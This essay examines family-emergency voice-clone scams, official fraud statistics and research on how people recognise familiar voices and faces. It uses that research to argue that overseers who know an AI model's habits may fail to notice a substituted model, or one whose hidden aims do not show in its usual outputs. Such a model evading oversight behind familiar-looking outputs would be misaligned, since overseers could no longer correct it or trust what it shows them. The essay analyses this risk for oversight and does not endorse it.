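# Why people fail to detect imitations of those they know, and what this implies for AI oversight

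## Family-emergency scams and the argument about AI overseers

In a family-emergency scam, a caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as someone acting for that relative, and asks for money. The best-known form is the grandparent scam, where the supposed relative is a grandchild. Since at least 2023, US agencies have warned that some callers use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made from recordings of a particular person to sound like them.

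Many of the people who pay have known the real grandchild since birth, so the fraud is relevant to whether knowing someone well protects against an imitation. It is also the starting point of an argument that people who supervise an AI model and know its habits from long use might accept a substitute or an altered model for the same reason that a grandparent accepts the wrong voice. The strength of the comparison depends partly on how the calls work and how much their success depends on the voice.

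### How a call runs

Before calling, scammers mine social media or buy stolen personal data, according to a notice from the Town of Medfield in Massachusetts, and build a story to fit one family. Orrick's *FCC issues consumer alert on “grandparent scam” robocalls targeting the elderly* (2025), a law firm's summary of a warning from the US telephone regulator, gives names and travel plans as examples of what they look for. Some callers also "spoof" the caller ID, falsifying the number or name on the victim's display. The US Postal Service warned in a 2023 bulletin that the display may show the grandchild's real name.

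Emily Wu, an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, describes a caller who may speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different. The supposed grandchild immediately claims to have been in an accident or arrested, and to need bail. In some versions, the emergency is as ordinary as a car repair.

The caller begs the grandparent to tell nobody. In Wu's account, the "grandkid" may claim to be under a gag order or say they don't want their parents to know. Secrecy helps the scammer because the parents could probably find out within minutes where their child is.

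At this point the scammer posing as the grandchild may hand the phone to a supposed lawyer or police officer. Wu describes a second scammer who plays a lawyer and claims to need money to represent the grandchild in court. A grandmother has some idea of how her grandson sounds, but she doesn't know his lawyer's voice, so she can't compare the voice on the line with one she remembers. The first scammer may therefore have to imitate the grandson for only a few sentences.

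The caller ends by asking for payment, usually by a method that is hard to reverse. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) summarises a November 2026 FTC alert that lists wire transfers, cryptocurrency, payment apps and gift cards. A scammer who asks for gift cards may want only the numbers on the back. Other callers ask for cash. USPS describes victims who post it to an address they have been given, and Wu describes a courier who comes to the door. She adds that scammers may keep calling after the first payment to ask for more money by wire or by mail.

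### An old fraud and a new tool

None of this requires software that can clone a voice. AARP, the American organisation for older people, says that the grandparent scam has been around for many years and treats cloning as a new variation. Parts of the script still fit the older method. A caller who whispers or explains why he sounds odd is preparing for the possibility that he doesn't sound like the grandson, which would be unnecessary with a good clone. In a leaflet on the fraud, the FTC says that details from social networking sites and a relative's hacked email account make an impostor convincing.

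A voice can now be copied from a short recording. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the process. A program called a speaker encoder reduces a recording of the target to a speaker representation, a set of numbers that represents what is distinctive in that voice. The user types the words for the clone to speak. An acoustic model, already trained on a large body of speech, combines the text with the speaker representation to produce acoustic features, which specify roughly how much energy the sound should have at each frequency from moment to moment. A vocoder then turns those features into a waveform that a phone can play. A short recording is enough because the training has already covered how people speak in general, so the recording only has to supply what is particular to one speaker. Older systems joined recorded fragments of speech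 end to end and needed a new database of recordings for each voice.

The figure most often cited in the press, three seconds of audio, comes from McAfee, which sells security software. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that in McAfee's tests a three-second clip produced a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. That score does not measure whether the speaker's mother would believe the clone. The evidence on access to the tools is firmer. Arshad also reports that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six popular cloning products for an assessment published in March 2025, and four of them let its researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. Those four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent, and users ticked a box to declare a legal right to the voice.

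### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893.3 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 3,143 of them and lost $352.5 million. Press coverage of cloned voices often draws on the total number of AI-related complaints and this older group's losses. In all, the center received just over a million complaints that year, with losses of $20.9 billion.

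Neither number is a count of voice clones. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label therefore covers complaints about fake investment advisers whose messages came from a chatbot, invented job applicants and forged celebrity endorsements, as well as complaints from victims who only suspect that AI was involved. The FBI also breaks down the losses by type of crime.

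| Type of crime (AI-related complaints only) | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests to firms) | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud, including grandparent scams | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million |
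| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| All AI-related complaints, as the FBI totals them | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, reports that investment fraud makes up about 71% of the total losses. Without that figure, a reader could attribute the whole sum to family-emergency calls, because the article opens with a grandchild's voice on the phone.

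The FBI puts 2025 losses to "distress" scams, in which cloning technology mimics a loved one in trouble, at over $5 million, about 0.6% of the AI-related total. It may count some family-emergency calls as extortion instead, since its definition of extortion includes threats of physical harm, and a fake kidnapping is such a threat. Including all AI-related extortion would bring the sum to roughly $8 million, still under 1% of the total.

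The $352 million lost by older people isn't broken down by type of crime, but it averages about $112,000 a complaint. Across all ages, AI-related investment fraud averages about $145,000, and AI-related confidence and romance fraud about $30,000. The average for older people looks much more like savings lost to a false investment than bail money sent in a family-emergency scam, though this is only suggestive because a few very large losses can distort an average.

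The FBI's numbers have other weaknesses. The crime types in its AI breakdown add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of the totals, although each complaint is supposed to have exactly one type. The age figures leave out people who did not give their age. The numbers also can't show a trend, because the bureau had not published AI losses before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

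Roy, in *Signs a relative may be caught in a scam*, cites a larger and still broader figure from the FTC, which estimates that Americans lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times the figure for 2020. These scams include those in which someone poses as a bank, the police, an immigration official or a new romantic partner. Most of these are institutions or strangers to the victim, so there is no remembered voice to imitate.

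### How often callers use a clone

None of these figures shows how many family-emergency callers used a clone. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance comes a little closer. Arshad reports that an estimated 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025, and that 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a person's voice or appearance. But the survey covers scams of every kind and relies on what victims noticed or believed. Arshad points out that the 12% may be too low, because victims do not always realise that a scammer used AI. It could also be too high, because victims who have read about voice cloning may use it to explain why they believed a stranger, whether or not the scammer used a clone.

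The best-known individual cases also lack confirmation that the voice was cloned. Gary Schildhorn testified at a hearing in November 2023 about a call that seemed to come from his son Brett. According to AARP, he said "there was no doubt in my mind that it was his voice", down to the exact cadence. The deception ended when Brett appeared on a video call, unharmed. Schildhorn thinks the caller used a clone, and he may well be right, but AARP reports this as his belief.

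One morning in May 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, from an unknown number and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. When her daughter was not at the grocery store where he had promised to release her, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work all day. The headline of Arshad's article states as fact that scammers cloned the daughter's voice, but the article's support for this is the mother's impression of a short burst of sobbing, and the police were still investigating.

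A victim's testimony is good evidence of whose voice they thought they heard, but poor evidence of how the sound was made. Before voice cloning was available, impostors had only their own voices, and some grandparents believed them. A parent's certainty is therefore not enough to establish whether the voice was a clone or a stranger who sounded frightened. An investigator would need a recording of the call, the scammer's equipment or a confession to settle the matter.

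Some cases outside the family are better documented. Hong Kong police said that fraudsters used deepfakes of a company's chief financial officer on a video call in 2024, and that a finance worker paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. Sun and colleagues mention robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and went to voters during the US primaries that same year. So criminals and political operatives use synthetic voices and faces on real targets. But most voters know Biden's voice from broadcasts, which differs from knowing a daughter's voice.

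Prosecutors have brought large cases without needing evidence of voice cloning. Orrick describes a US indictment of 25 Canadian nationals, made public in March 2025, over grandparent scams against elderly people in more than 40 states. The callers allegedly posed as relatives, which takes a phone, a script and a few facts about the family. The FCC issued its warning on cloned voices at about the same time, but the warning describes a technique and is not evidence that the defendants used it.

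The family calls are therefore better evidence about imitation in general than about voice clones. People have paid strangers who pretended to be a relative they knew well. In an unknown share of cases, the stranger used a synthetic copy of the relative's voice. In others, a poor likeness was enough, so it is unclear how much the likeness contributed.

### Recognition, authentication and overseers

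*Familiarity* means knowledge of a particular person or model gained through repeated contact. A grandmother has it with her grandson, and a programmer who has worked with one AI model every day for six months has a weaker form of it. She knows how the model phrases explanations and lays out code, which mistakes it tends to make, and which requests it refuses.

*Recognition* is judging a source's identity because it matches what one remembers of that source. A grandmother who hears "Grandma, it's me" and immediately thinks the caller is Daniel has recognised him, rightly or wrongly. She will nearly always be right, because nearly everyone who rings her and sounds like Daniel is Daniel.

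*Authentication* means establishing who or what a source is with a check that an imitator would be unlikely to pass. If she hangs up and dials Daniel's own number, she is authenticating. In ordinary life, recognition and authentication give the same answer, and recognition is much quicker. They give different answers when someone deliberately produces the match that recognition relies on.

An *overseer* is a person or system that reviews an AI model's outputs or actions and can correct or stop it. Examples include a programmer who reads code the model wrote before it goes into a product, an analyst who goes through logs of what an AI agent did overnight, and an AI model that flags another model's suspicious actions. Someone who reads a chatbot's answers but cannot correct or stop it is not an overseer.

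### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. People who know someone well often accept a good imitation of that person.
2. They do so because they judge by match with expectation. The source resembles what they remember, and they take the resemblance as settling who it is.
3. Overseers who know a model judge it in the same way.
4. A model that is not what its overseers take it for can still produce the outputs they expect.

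From these it follows that overseers' familiarity with a model protects them little against a model that is not what they take it for.

The first premise is true only if people often fail to detect imitations of someone they know personally, at least when the imitation is good. A handful of striking cases would not show that such failures are common, and a study in which strangers listen to unknown voices provides only indirect evidence.

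The second premise is about why victims pay, and the step from families to AI depends on it. If victims pay mainly because the caller frightens and rushes them, their mistake would tell us little about an engineer who reads a model's output under no such pressure. But if they pay because the voice matches their memory of a relative, the same mistake could occur wherever people identify a source by how well it matches memory, even when they are calm.

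The argument moves from grandparents to overseers with the third premise, which is that overseers in practice decide whether a model is behaving as it should by comparing its output with what they have come to expect from it. A developer might do this without consciously asking herself the question, by approving code because it looks like the code she got yesterday.

In the fourth premise, which is about models, "not what they take it for" covers more than one situation. A provider might serve a different model under the name of the one users believe they are using, or the model might be the right one but have aims or dispositions that its usual outputs do not reveal. The premise requires only that the outputs overseers actually look at are close enough to the usual ones to raise no questions.

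The conclusion is only about familiarity. An overseer might still discover the difference by other means, such as a check that amounts to authentication. It also doesn't follow that a newcomer would do better than an experienced overseer. That stronger claim would need evidence that experience with a model makes people check it less.

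## How people recognise voices and faces they know

Psychologists have mostly studied recognition in experiments where nobody was trying to deceive the listener. Those experiments are relevant to the argument's first two premises because they show how recognition depends on a match with memory and how loose that match can be.

### Telling people apart and telling people together

A person's voice varies from one occasion to the next. Daniel sounds different when he shouts, talks to a baby or has a cold, so recognising him involves two tasks. His grandmother must notice that Daniel and his brother are different people, which psychologists call telling people apart. She must also notice that Daniel laughing and Daniel giving a speech are the same person, which they call telling people together. Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Flexible voices* that most earlier research dealt only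 with telling people apart, because researchers used tightly controlled recordings in which each voice varied little.

A sorting task measures both telling speakers apart and "telling together", which means recognising that different clips come from the same speaker. The listener gets a set of unlabelled clips and drags them into piles, one for each speaker they think they can hear, without knowing how many speakers there are. Listeners fail to tell speakers apart when they put two speakers in one pile, and fail to tell together when they split one speaker across several piles.

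Lavan, Burston and Garrido (2019), in *How many voices did you hear?*, built a task of this kind from the television series *Orange Is the New Black*. Each set had 30 clips of about three seconds, 15 from each of two female characters. Every clip of a character came from a different scene. Of the 138 listeners in the analysis, 68 had watched more than one season and 70 had never seen the programme. The table gives medians, and the correct number of voices was always two.

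| Pair of characters | Voices heard: viewers | Voices heard: non-viewers | Same-speaker pairs put together: viewers | Same-speaker pairs put together: non-viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicky and Alex | 3 | 4 | 88% | 64% |
| Piper and Alex | 3 | 7 | 93% | 46% |
| Piper and Nicky | 3 | 9 | 81% | 18% |

Both groups were good at telling the women apart. In each group, the median listener wrongly put together no more than 4% of the pairs of recordings that came from different women. But the non-viewers had trouble recognising when recordings came from the same woman, because they mistook a change in her way of speaking for a change of speaker.

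Jenkins and colleagues had found the same with faces in 2011. Lavan and colleagues recount that Jenkins's team gave people 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities to sort. The photographs came from the internet and varied in lighting, angle and hairstyle. Dutch participants, who knew the celebrities, typically made two piles. British participants, who didn't, made a median of 7.5, though they rarely put the two celebrities in the same pile. In a later version, Andrews and colleagues told people that the photographs showed two individuals, and even people who had never seen the faces sorted them accurately. They could evidently see the likeness between two pictures of one person, but without being told the number of people, they couldn't judge whether a difference between pictures meant a different person.

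*Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity* (Stevenage, Symons and colleagues, 2019) tested listeners who knew the speakers in person rather than from television. Listeners sorted 52 clips of three university lecturers reading a children's story into one pile per speaker. Students and colleagues who knew the lecturers heard 3.20 speakers on average, and strangers heard 6.87. Here familiarity also helped listeners tell the speakers apart. Those who knew the lecturers put an average of one clip in the wrong person's pile, while strangers misplaced about ten. The three women read the same story in the same manner, so they were probably easier to confuse than television characters in dozens of different scenes. Familiarity may therefore help people tell speakers apart mainly when the voices are alike, which is the case that matters for detecting an imitation.

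Knowing a regional accent is a poor substitute for knowing the speaker. Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2023), in *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, found that a familiar accent gave a significant advantage only to listeners who already knew the speakers.

### Why recognition has to be tolerant

*A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* (Lavan and McGettigan, 2023) describes one influential account of voice recognition, proposed by Lavner and colleagues. In this account, a listener has a rough average of all the voices they have heard, and remembers each known voice by how it differs from that average. When someone speaks, the listener registers how the voice differs from the average and compares this with the differences they remember. If one is a close enough match, the listener recognises the person.

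The mistakes Daniel's grandmother makes depend on how small a difference counts as "small enough". With a very strict limit, she would recognise him when he sounded normal but take him for a stranger when he had a cold, rang from a station platform or was crying. A looser limit would prevent those mistakes, but she would also take some other people's voices for his.

The limit can be looser for some changes than for others. If she has learned that Daniel's voice rises when he is excited and goes hoarse in winter, she can accept those changes and still reject one that he never makes. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* (Stevenage, Singh and Dixey, 2023) raises the possibility that a remembered voice is a region in the space of possible voices instead of a single point. The researchers also asked 40 students to pair recordings of people talking with recordings of the same people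 singing. This was harder than pairing two recordings of speech, particularly when the students didn't know the singers.

People can recognise a familiar voice without a second recording to compare it with. Some people with brain injuries can judge whether two clips of unfamiliar voices come from the same speaker but can't recognise voices they know, and others have the reverse problem. Lavan and McGettigan point out that the studies that found this pattern changed the task and the familiarity of the voices together, so it is unclear which mattered. Still, a grandmother on the phone faces the recognition task, because she hears only one voice and must compare it with her memory.

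### What people remember of a voice

People's memory for familiar voices can be very good. In *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) tested people in romantic relationships on sounds such as "um" and "mm", which lasted 0.59 seconds on average. Listeners identified each sound as coming from their partner, a voice they had just practised, or a new voice. They were right 91.3% of the time for their partner, 64.4% for the practised voice and 47.2% for the new one. A control group who had learned the partners' voices only through practice scored 62.7% on them, so the advantage came from the relationship rather than from anything distinctive in those voices.

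Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, went on to look at what happens in the brain. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and analysed data from 26 listeners. Each listener heard three voices that matched in accent and apparent sex:

- a friend, colleague or partner, whom the listener had known for 6.9 years on average;
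- "Alex", a stranger whose voice the listener had practised recognising, with feedback, before the scan;
- "Charlie", a stranger whom the listener had heard in only six short clips.

The clips were two to three seconds of natural speech, recorded while the speakers played a spot-the-difference game. In the scanner, listeners pressed a button to identify the speaker and were right 98.9% of the time for the person they knew, 87.6% for Alex and 85.4% for Charlie. Their accuracy for Alex had been 96% in the last practice session, but it dropped when they had to cope with new clips, a new competing voice and scanner noise. People can therefore score highly after brief practice and still recognise the voice less reliably in harder conditions.

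The researchers then compared the brain's responses to every pair of clips, in regions that respond to voices, faces and people. They measured the difference between two responses as one minus their correlation, and adjusted for differences in the clips' average sound spectra. Responses to the friend's voice varied most from clip to clip. Responses to Alex and Charlie varied less, and by similar amounts. The researchers had expected responses to the friend to be the most uniform, because the listener was hearing the same person, someone they knew well, each time.

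Kanber and colleagues take this as a sign that people remember how a familiar voice varies, perhaps alongside an average of it. That would fit the idea of a region. They also raise another possible explanation, that someone listening to a friend may be picking up the friend's mood or intentions, which differ from one remark to the next. The experiment was not designed to distinguish a more detailed memory of the voice from richer thoughts about the person.

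### Mistakes among people who know each other

The near-perfect scores come from tests with three possible answers, one of which was the friend or partner. *Telephone speaker recognition amongst members of a close social network* (Foulkes and Barron, 2000) describes a task closer to an unexpected phone call. Ten male university friends who had lived in shared accommodation for two years each left the same scripted message on an answering machine from a mobile phone, as did two men from outside the group. The friends then listened to extracts of eight to ten seconds and tried to name the speakers.

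The listeners found some voices easy to identify but consistently misidentified several others. They sometimes mistook each of the outsiders for a member of the group, and one man failed to recognise his own voice. They most easily identified friends with strong regional accents, other peculiarities of speech, or unusually high or low voices, and had more trouble with men whose pitch was close to the group's average. This matters for the first premise because the outsiders weren't trying to imitate anybody. But it was a small study of one household's friends, and the message was scripted, so listeners couldn't identify speakers by their choice of words.

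Whispering removes pitch altogether. Researchers tested how well people recognise whispered voices in a group of eleven women who worked together at a cosmetics shop and had known each other for between eight months and four years. Six of the women and three outsiders recorded phrases in a normal voice and in a whisper. Ten of the women then listened on good headphones and chose between the six names and "stranger". They correctly named a colleague 71% of the time from four whispered syllables, which lasted about half a second. Guessing would have been right about 14% of the time. They reached 87% with sixteen whispered syllables and 93% with four syllables of normal speech.

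The listeners did much worse with the two women they had never met. Depending on the test, they correctly called these women strangers only 26% to 36% of the time, and the problem persisted when the women spoke normally. One of the women had the same regional accent as a colleague, and listeners regularly mistook her for that colleague. Two women are too few to show how people respond to strangers in general, but Yarmey and colleagues had also found many false recognitions in a larger experiment with whispered voices in 2001. A scammer who speaks softly may benefit in the same way, since the grandmother has less information about his voice and may fill in the name of someone she knows.

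Accuracy also depended heavily on whose voice it was. For the short whispers, the researchers' statistical model estimated accuracy at 48% to 78% across listeners, but 18% to 94% across speakers. Some people's voices are therefore much easier to mistake for somebody else's, however well their friends know them. A good clone might reduce the difference between speakers, because it would copy the accent and pitch that make a distinctive voice easy to recognise.

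Phone lines also make voices harder to recognise. In *Telephone transmission and earwitnesses*, McDougall, Nolan and Hudson (2016) played one of five voices to 100 people and asked them a week later to pick it out of a voice parade, the spoken equivalent of a police line-up. When both recordings were of studio quality, 76% chose correctly, compared with 64% when both were of telephone quality. When the quality differed, 60% chose correctly if they had heard the studio recording first, but only 32% if they had heard the telephone recording first. These listeners had heard the voice only once. A grandmother who talks to Daniel on the phone every week may do much better, but part of what she has learned from those calls is to disregard the distortion.

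Researchers know much less about familiar voices in distress. According to *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, a review of work on emotion in the voice, most studies have used speakers the listeners didn't know. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations* cites experiments in which people struggled to match emotional speech with neutral speech they had heard at another time. Its own results suggest that intense emotion can even make it hard to tell a speaker's sex.

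The closest evidence on familiar voices comes from a task, summarised by Stevenage and colleagues, in which people sorted clips of the two main characters of the television series *Breaking Bad* into one pile per speaker. Viewers of the series who heard shouting and other highly expressive speech most often made two piles, the correct number. But they put clips of different characters in the same pile more often than with calmer speech, and so did people who had never seen the series. Strong emotion may make two people sound more alike. If so, a short burst of sobbing, like the one Deborah Del Mastro heard, is a particularly poor way to identify a daughter.

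Listeners may also tolerate only the kinds of variation they have already heard. Lavan, Scott and McGettigan found in 2016 that students were better than strangers at judging whether two sounds came from the same lecturer, but laughter made the task harder for both groups. Kanber and colleagues report one suggested reason, that the students had rarely heard their lecturers laugh. A grandmother may likewise know Daniel's ordinary voice very well but not have heard him sob since he was six. None of these experiments asked parents or grandparents to recognise a crying relative.

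### Two predictions about fakes

Knowing someone well could make an imitation of them easier or harder to detect. A mother has heard her daughter thousands of times and in many moods, so she might catch a wrong rhythm, or an odd way of saying "Mum", that a stranger would miss. But she has also learned that her daughter's voice changes with colds, bad lines and tears, so when something sounds wrong she has an explanation ready. In a family-emergency scam, the caller often supplies one. Both effects could occur in the same listener, who notices a flaw and then explains it away.

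The experiment with couples tested a similar question, using altered recordings rather than fakes. Kanber and colleagues used a computer to shift the pitch of recorded sentences by two or four semitones and to change the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. They had no clear prediction, because knowing a partner's voice might lead people to accept larger changes or to reject smaller ones.

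Familiarity with their partner's voice led listeners to reject altered versions of it. They recognised the unaltered voice 98.9% of the time, but only 87.1% of the time after the smaller change and 62.2% after the larger one. Their accuracy for a practised voice fell less steeply, in part because it was lower to begin with. They mistook another voice for their partner's in fewer than 4% of cases at every level of change. The researchers compare these results with a 2018 study by Chauhan and Gobbini, who blended familiar faces with unfamiliar ones. People saw a blend as someone they knew only if at least 60% of it came from that person's face.

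These results favour the view that familiarity makes people stricter, but they don't carry over easily to voice clones. The computer moved the partner's voice away from how it normally sounds, whereas a clone is meant to stay within the person's normal range. The voices that listeners rarely mistook for their partner's belonged to people who weren't imitating anyone. The listeners also had no reason to make allowances for an odd-sounding voice, since nobody had told them that their partner was hurt or calling from a police station.

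## Whether knowing someone helps in detecting a clone

The couples who rejected altered versions of each other's voices never heard a clone. Most researchers who have tested people on clones used listeners who had never heard the speaker before. Their results are a baseline for judging how much familiarity helps.

### How strangers do

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people living in the United States. They made the clones with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used for the fake Biden robocall, from recordings of each person answering only two prompts. They then had each clone say the words from that person's other recordings.

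In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips might be synthetic. The table shows how often the median listener answered "same person".

| The two clips | "Same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip of a speaker and a clip of that speaker's clone | 83% |
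| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11% |

The clones were therefore much better imitations than naturally similar voices, but they weren't perfect. Only 27% of listeners accepted every pair that included a clone, compared with about 59% who accepted every real pair from one speaker.

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They knew some of the voices were synthetic, and they correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. A grandmother answering the phone, by contrast, wants to know whether the caller is Daniel, and she may never wonder whether the voice is human unless something makes her suspicious.

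Listeners were better at spotting AI voices when the clips were longer and the speech was unscripted. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, although Barrington and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of the script from that of length. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep the conversation going. A scammer who sobs a few words and hands the phone to a "lawyer" gives the victim much less speech to judge.

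### Sensitivity and response bias

Percentages like these can mislead. A listener who calls every clip real is right about all the real clips and wrong about all the clones. If the test has equal numbers of each, she scores 50% without hearing any difference between them.

Researchers therefore measure two things separately. *Sensitivity*, written d', is how well a judge tells genuine items from fakes, apart from any leaning towards one answer. *Response bias*, written c, is the leaning itself. Both come from the same two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic items that the judge calls synthetic. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine items that she wrongly calls synthetic. Then:

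d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1.

The formulas assume that every item gives the judge some impression of artificiality. The strength of this impression follows one bell curve for genuine items and another, with the same spread, for synthetic items. The judge calls an item synthetic if the impression is above her threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d'. If it is zero, she can't tell the items apart, and if it is negative, the fakes seem more genuine to her than the genuine items do. The distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the curves is c. A positive c means that she needs a strong impression before she says "synthetic", so she leans towards "real", and a negative c means that she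 leans towards "synthetic".

Listeners who judged single clips in the study by Barrington and colleagues had average rates of H = 0.61 and F = 0.33, which give a d' of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.1. They had a modest ability to tell cloned voices from real ones and almost no bias toward either answer.

Other listeners have done worse. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 50 people in the UK a sentence from each of 40 human speakers and from each speaker's ElevenLabs clone. Listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the humans human 62% of the time. Average d' was 0.10, too close to zero to be evidence that they could tell the two apart, and a second group of 50 averaged only 0.13. Both groups were biased towards answering "human", with a c of 0.29 and 0.65. (The paper prints these with a minus sign because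 it counts "human" answers instead of "synthetic" ones.) The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from the recordings and chosen human clips without hesitations, so listeners had fewer clues than they would in conversation.

Listeners are also more likely to doubt real voices when they hear them alongside convincing fakes. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found that listeners called 40 human recordings human 62% of the time when the recordings were mixed with clones, and 81% of the time when the same recordings were mixed with less convincing synthetic voices.

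Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, looked for such doubt over a longer period. They ran a public online game in which 1,768 players judged clips from real speakers and from 138 synthesis systems, and compared the results with those from a similar game in 2021. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in 2021. But they accepted only 64.1% of the real clips as genuine, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recorded speech but are no worse at hearing flaws in synthetic speech.

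The formulas suggest that players' greater readiness to say "fake" is only part of the explanation. That alone would have led them to catch more fakes as well as reject more real clips, but they caught slightly fewer fakes. On the published averages, d' fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, while c moved from about 0 to −0.1. Players therefore leaned a little more towards "fake", but they also became worse at telling real clips from fakes, probably because the fakes had improved. They caught only 61% of the fakes from commercial systems, the kind that a scammer can most easily buy. The researchers' own automated detector was right 94.5% of the time, so the clips contained differences that most players missed. However, such detectors often do badly on fakes from systems that were not in their training data.

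### Familiar faces

The most detailed test of familiarity uses faces instead of voices. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, ran four online experiments with images they made in ChatGPT. They began with strangers' faces. They uploaded photographs of ordinary people and, for each one, asked for a new, fictional person with the same lighting, background and general appearance. They then adjusted the new images' colour, contrast and blur to match the originals.

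The researchers estimated from a statistical model that the 110 viewers identified 62% of the real photographs as real but only 20% of the synthetic faces as synthetic. Average d', which measures how well viewers told the two apart, was −0.50, so they judged synthetic faces to be real more often than real ones. Average c, which measures bias towards one answer, was 0.51, a clear bias towards "real".

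In their second experiment, Kramer and colleagues collected photographs of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and had ChatGPT produce a new image of each in a different pose. To pass as real, a fake now had to look like a photograph and like someone the viewer might know. Each of 115 viewers saw one image of every celebrity, labelled with the person's name, and half of the images were synthetic. After judging each image, viewers rated how familiar they had been with that person's face, from 1 to 7.

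Overall, viewers were right 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Average d' was 0.10 and c was 0.49. The researchers used their model to estimate that going from the lowest familiarity to the highest raised correct acceptance of real photographs from 59% to 79% but lowered detection of synthetic images from 34% to 29%.

The formulas show how both could happen. At the lowest familiarity, H is 0.34. Viewers accept 59% of the real photographs and wrongly call the other 41% synthetic, so F is 0.41. Since z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.41) is −0.23:

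d' = −0.41 − (−0.23) = −0.18

c = −½ × (−0.41 − 0.23) = 0.32

At the highest familiarity, H is 0.29 and F is 0.21, which gives a d' of 0.25 and a c of 0.68. These values are approximate because they come from averages across many viewers. Viewers who knew a celebrity's face very well discriminated slightly better than less familiar viewers but caught fewer fakes. They were much readier to say "real", so they correctly accepted more photographs but also accepted more fakes, about 71% of the synthetic images. For the target of a fraud, the expensive mistake is accepting a fake, and familiarity did not make that mistake less likely.

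The fall from 34% to 29% is less certain than the rise in accepting real photographs. The model gives a probability of about 96% that familiarity lowered detection, but the true drop could be close to zero. Differences in the quality of the fakes could also have caused it. Kramer and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT makes better likenesses of more famous people, because its training data probably contains more pictures of them. If so, the faces viewers knew best would also have had the best fakes. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that familiarity with a celebrity's face doesn't help much in catching a fake, and weaker evidence that it makes detection worse.

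### What a reference photograph adds

In the third experiment, Kramer and colleagues put the image in question between two other photographs of the same celebrity, both labelled as real, so the 127 viewers no longer had to rely on memory. They caught about 56% of the synthetic images, compared with about 32% for viewers who had seen the image alone. Some of the improvement came from greater suspicion, since they also accepted slightly fewer of the real photographs and their bias towards answering "real" (c) fell from 0.49 to 0.10. But their average ability to tell synthetic images from real ones (d') also rose, from 0.10 to 0.46.

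The table compares the two experiments. Its percentages are the model's estimates, and d' and c are calculated from them using the formulas.

| What viewers saw | Familiarity | Real photographs accepted | Synthetic images detected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | Lowest | 59% | 34% | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Image alone | Highest | 79% | 29% | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Image with two labelled photographs | Lowest | 55% | 55% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
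| Image with two labelled photographs | Highest | 69% | 57% | 0.67 | 0.16 |

With two labelled photographs to refer to, people who barely knew a celebrity were as sensitive to the difference between real and fake as people who knew the face very well and relied on memory alone. The less familiar group also caught nearly twice as many fakes, because they didn't share the familiar viewers' strong tendency to answer "real". Familiarity improved sensitivity about as much with the labelled photographs as without them, again mostly by helping people recognise real photographs as real.

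The labels mattered because they showed viewers which pictures they could trust. In the fourth experiment, 120 people saw three unlabeled pictures of a celebrity. Either one was synthetic or all three were real, and viewers had to pick out the fake or say that there wasn't one. With four possible answers, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Viewers were right 41% of the time overall, 50% when all the pictures were real and 33% when one was fake. After adjusting for differences between viewers and between celebrities, the model's estimate of how often viewers detected the fake was 26%, almost exactly chance.

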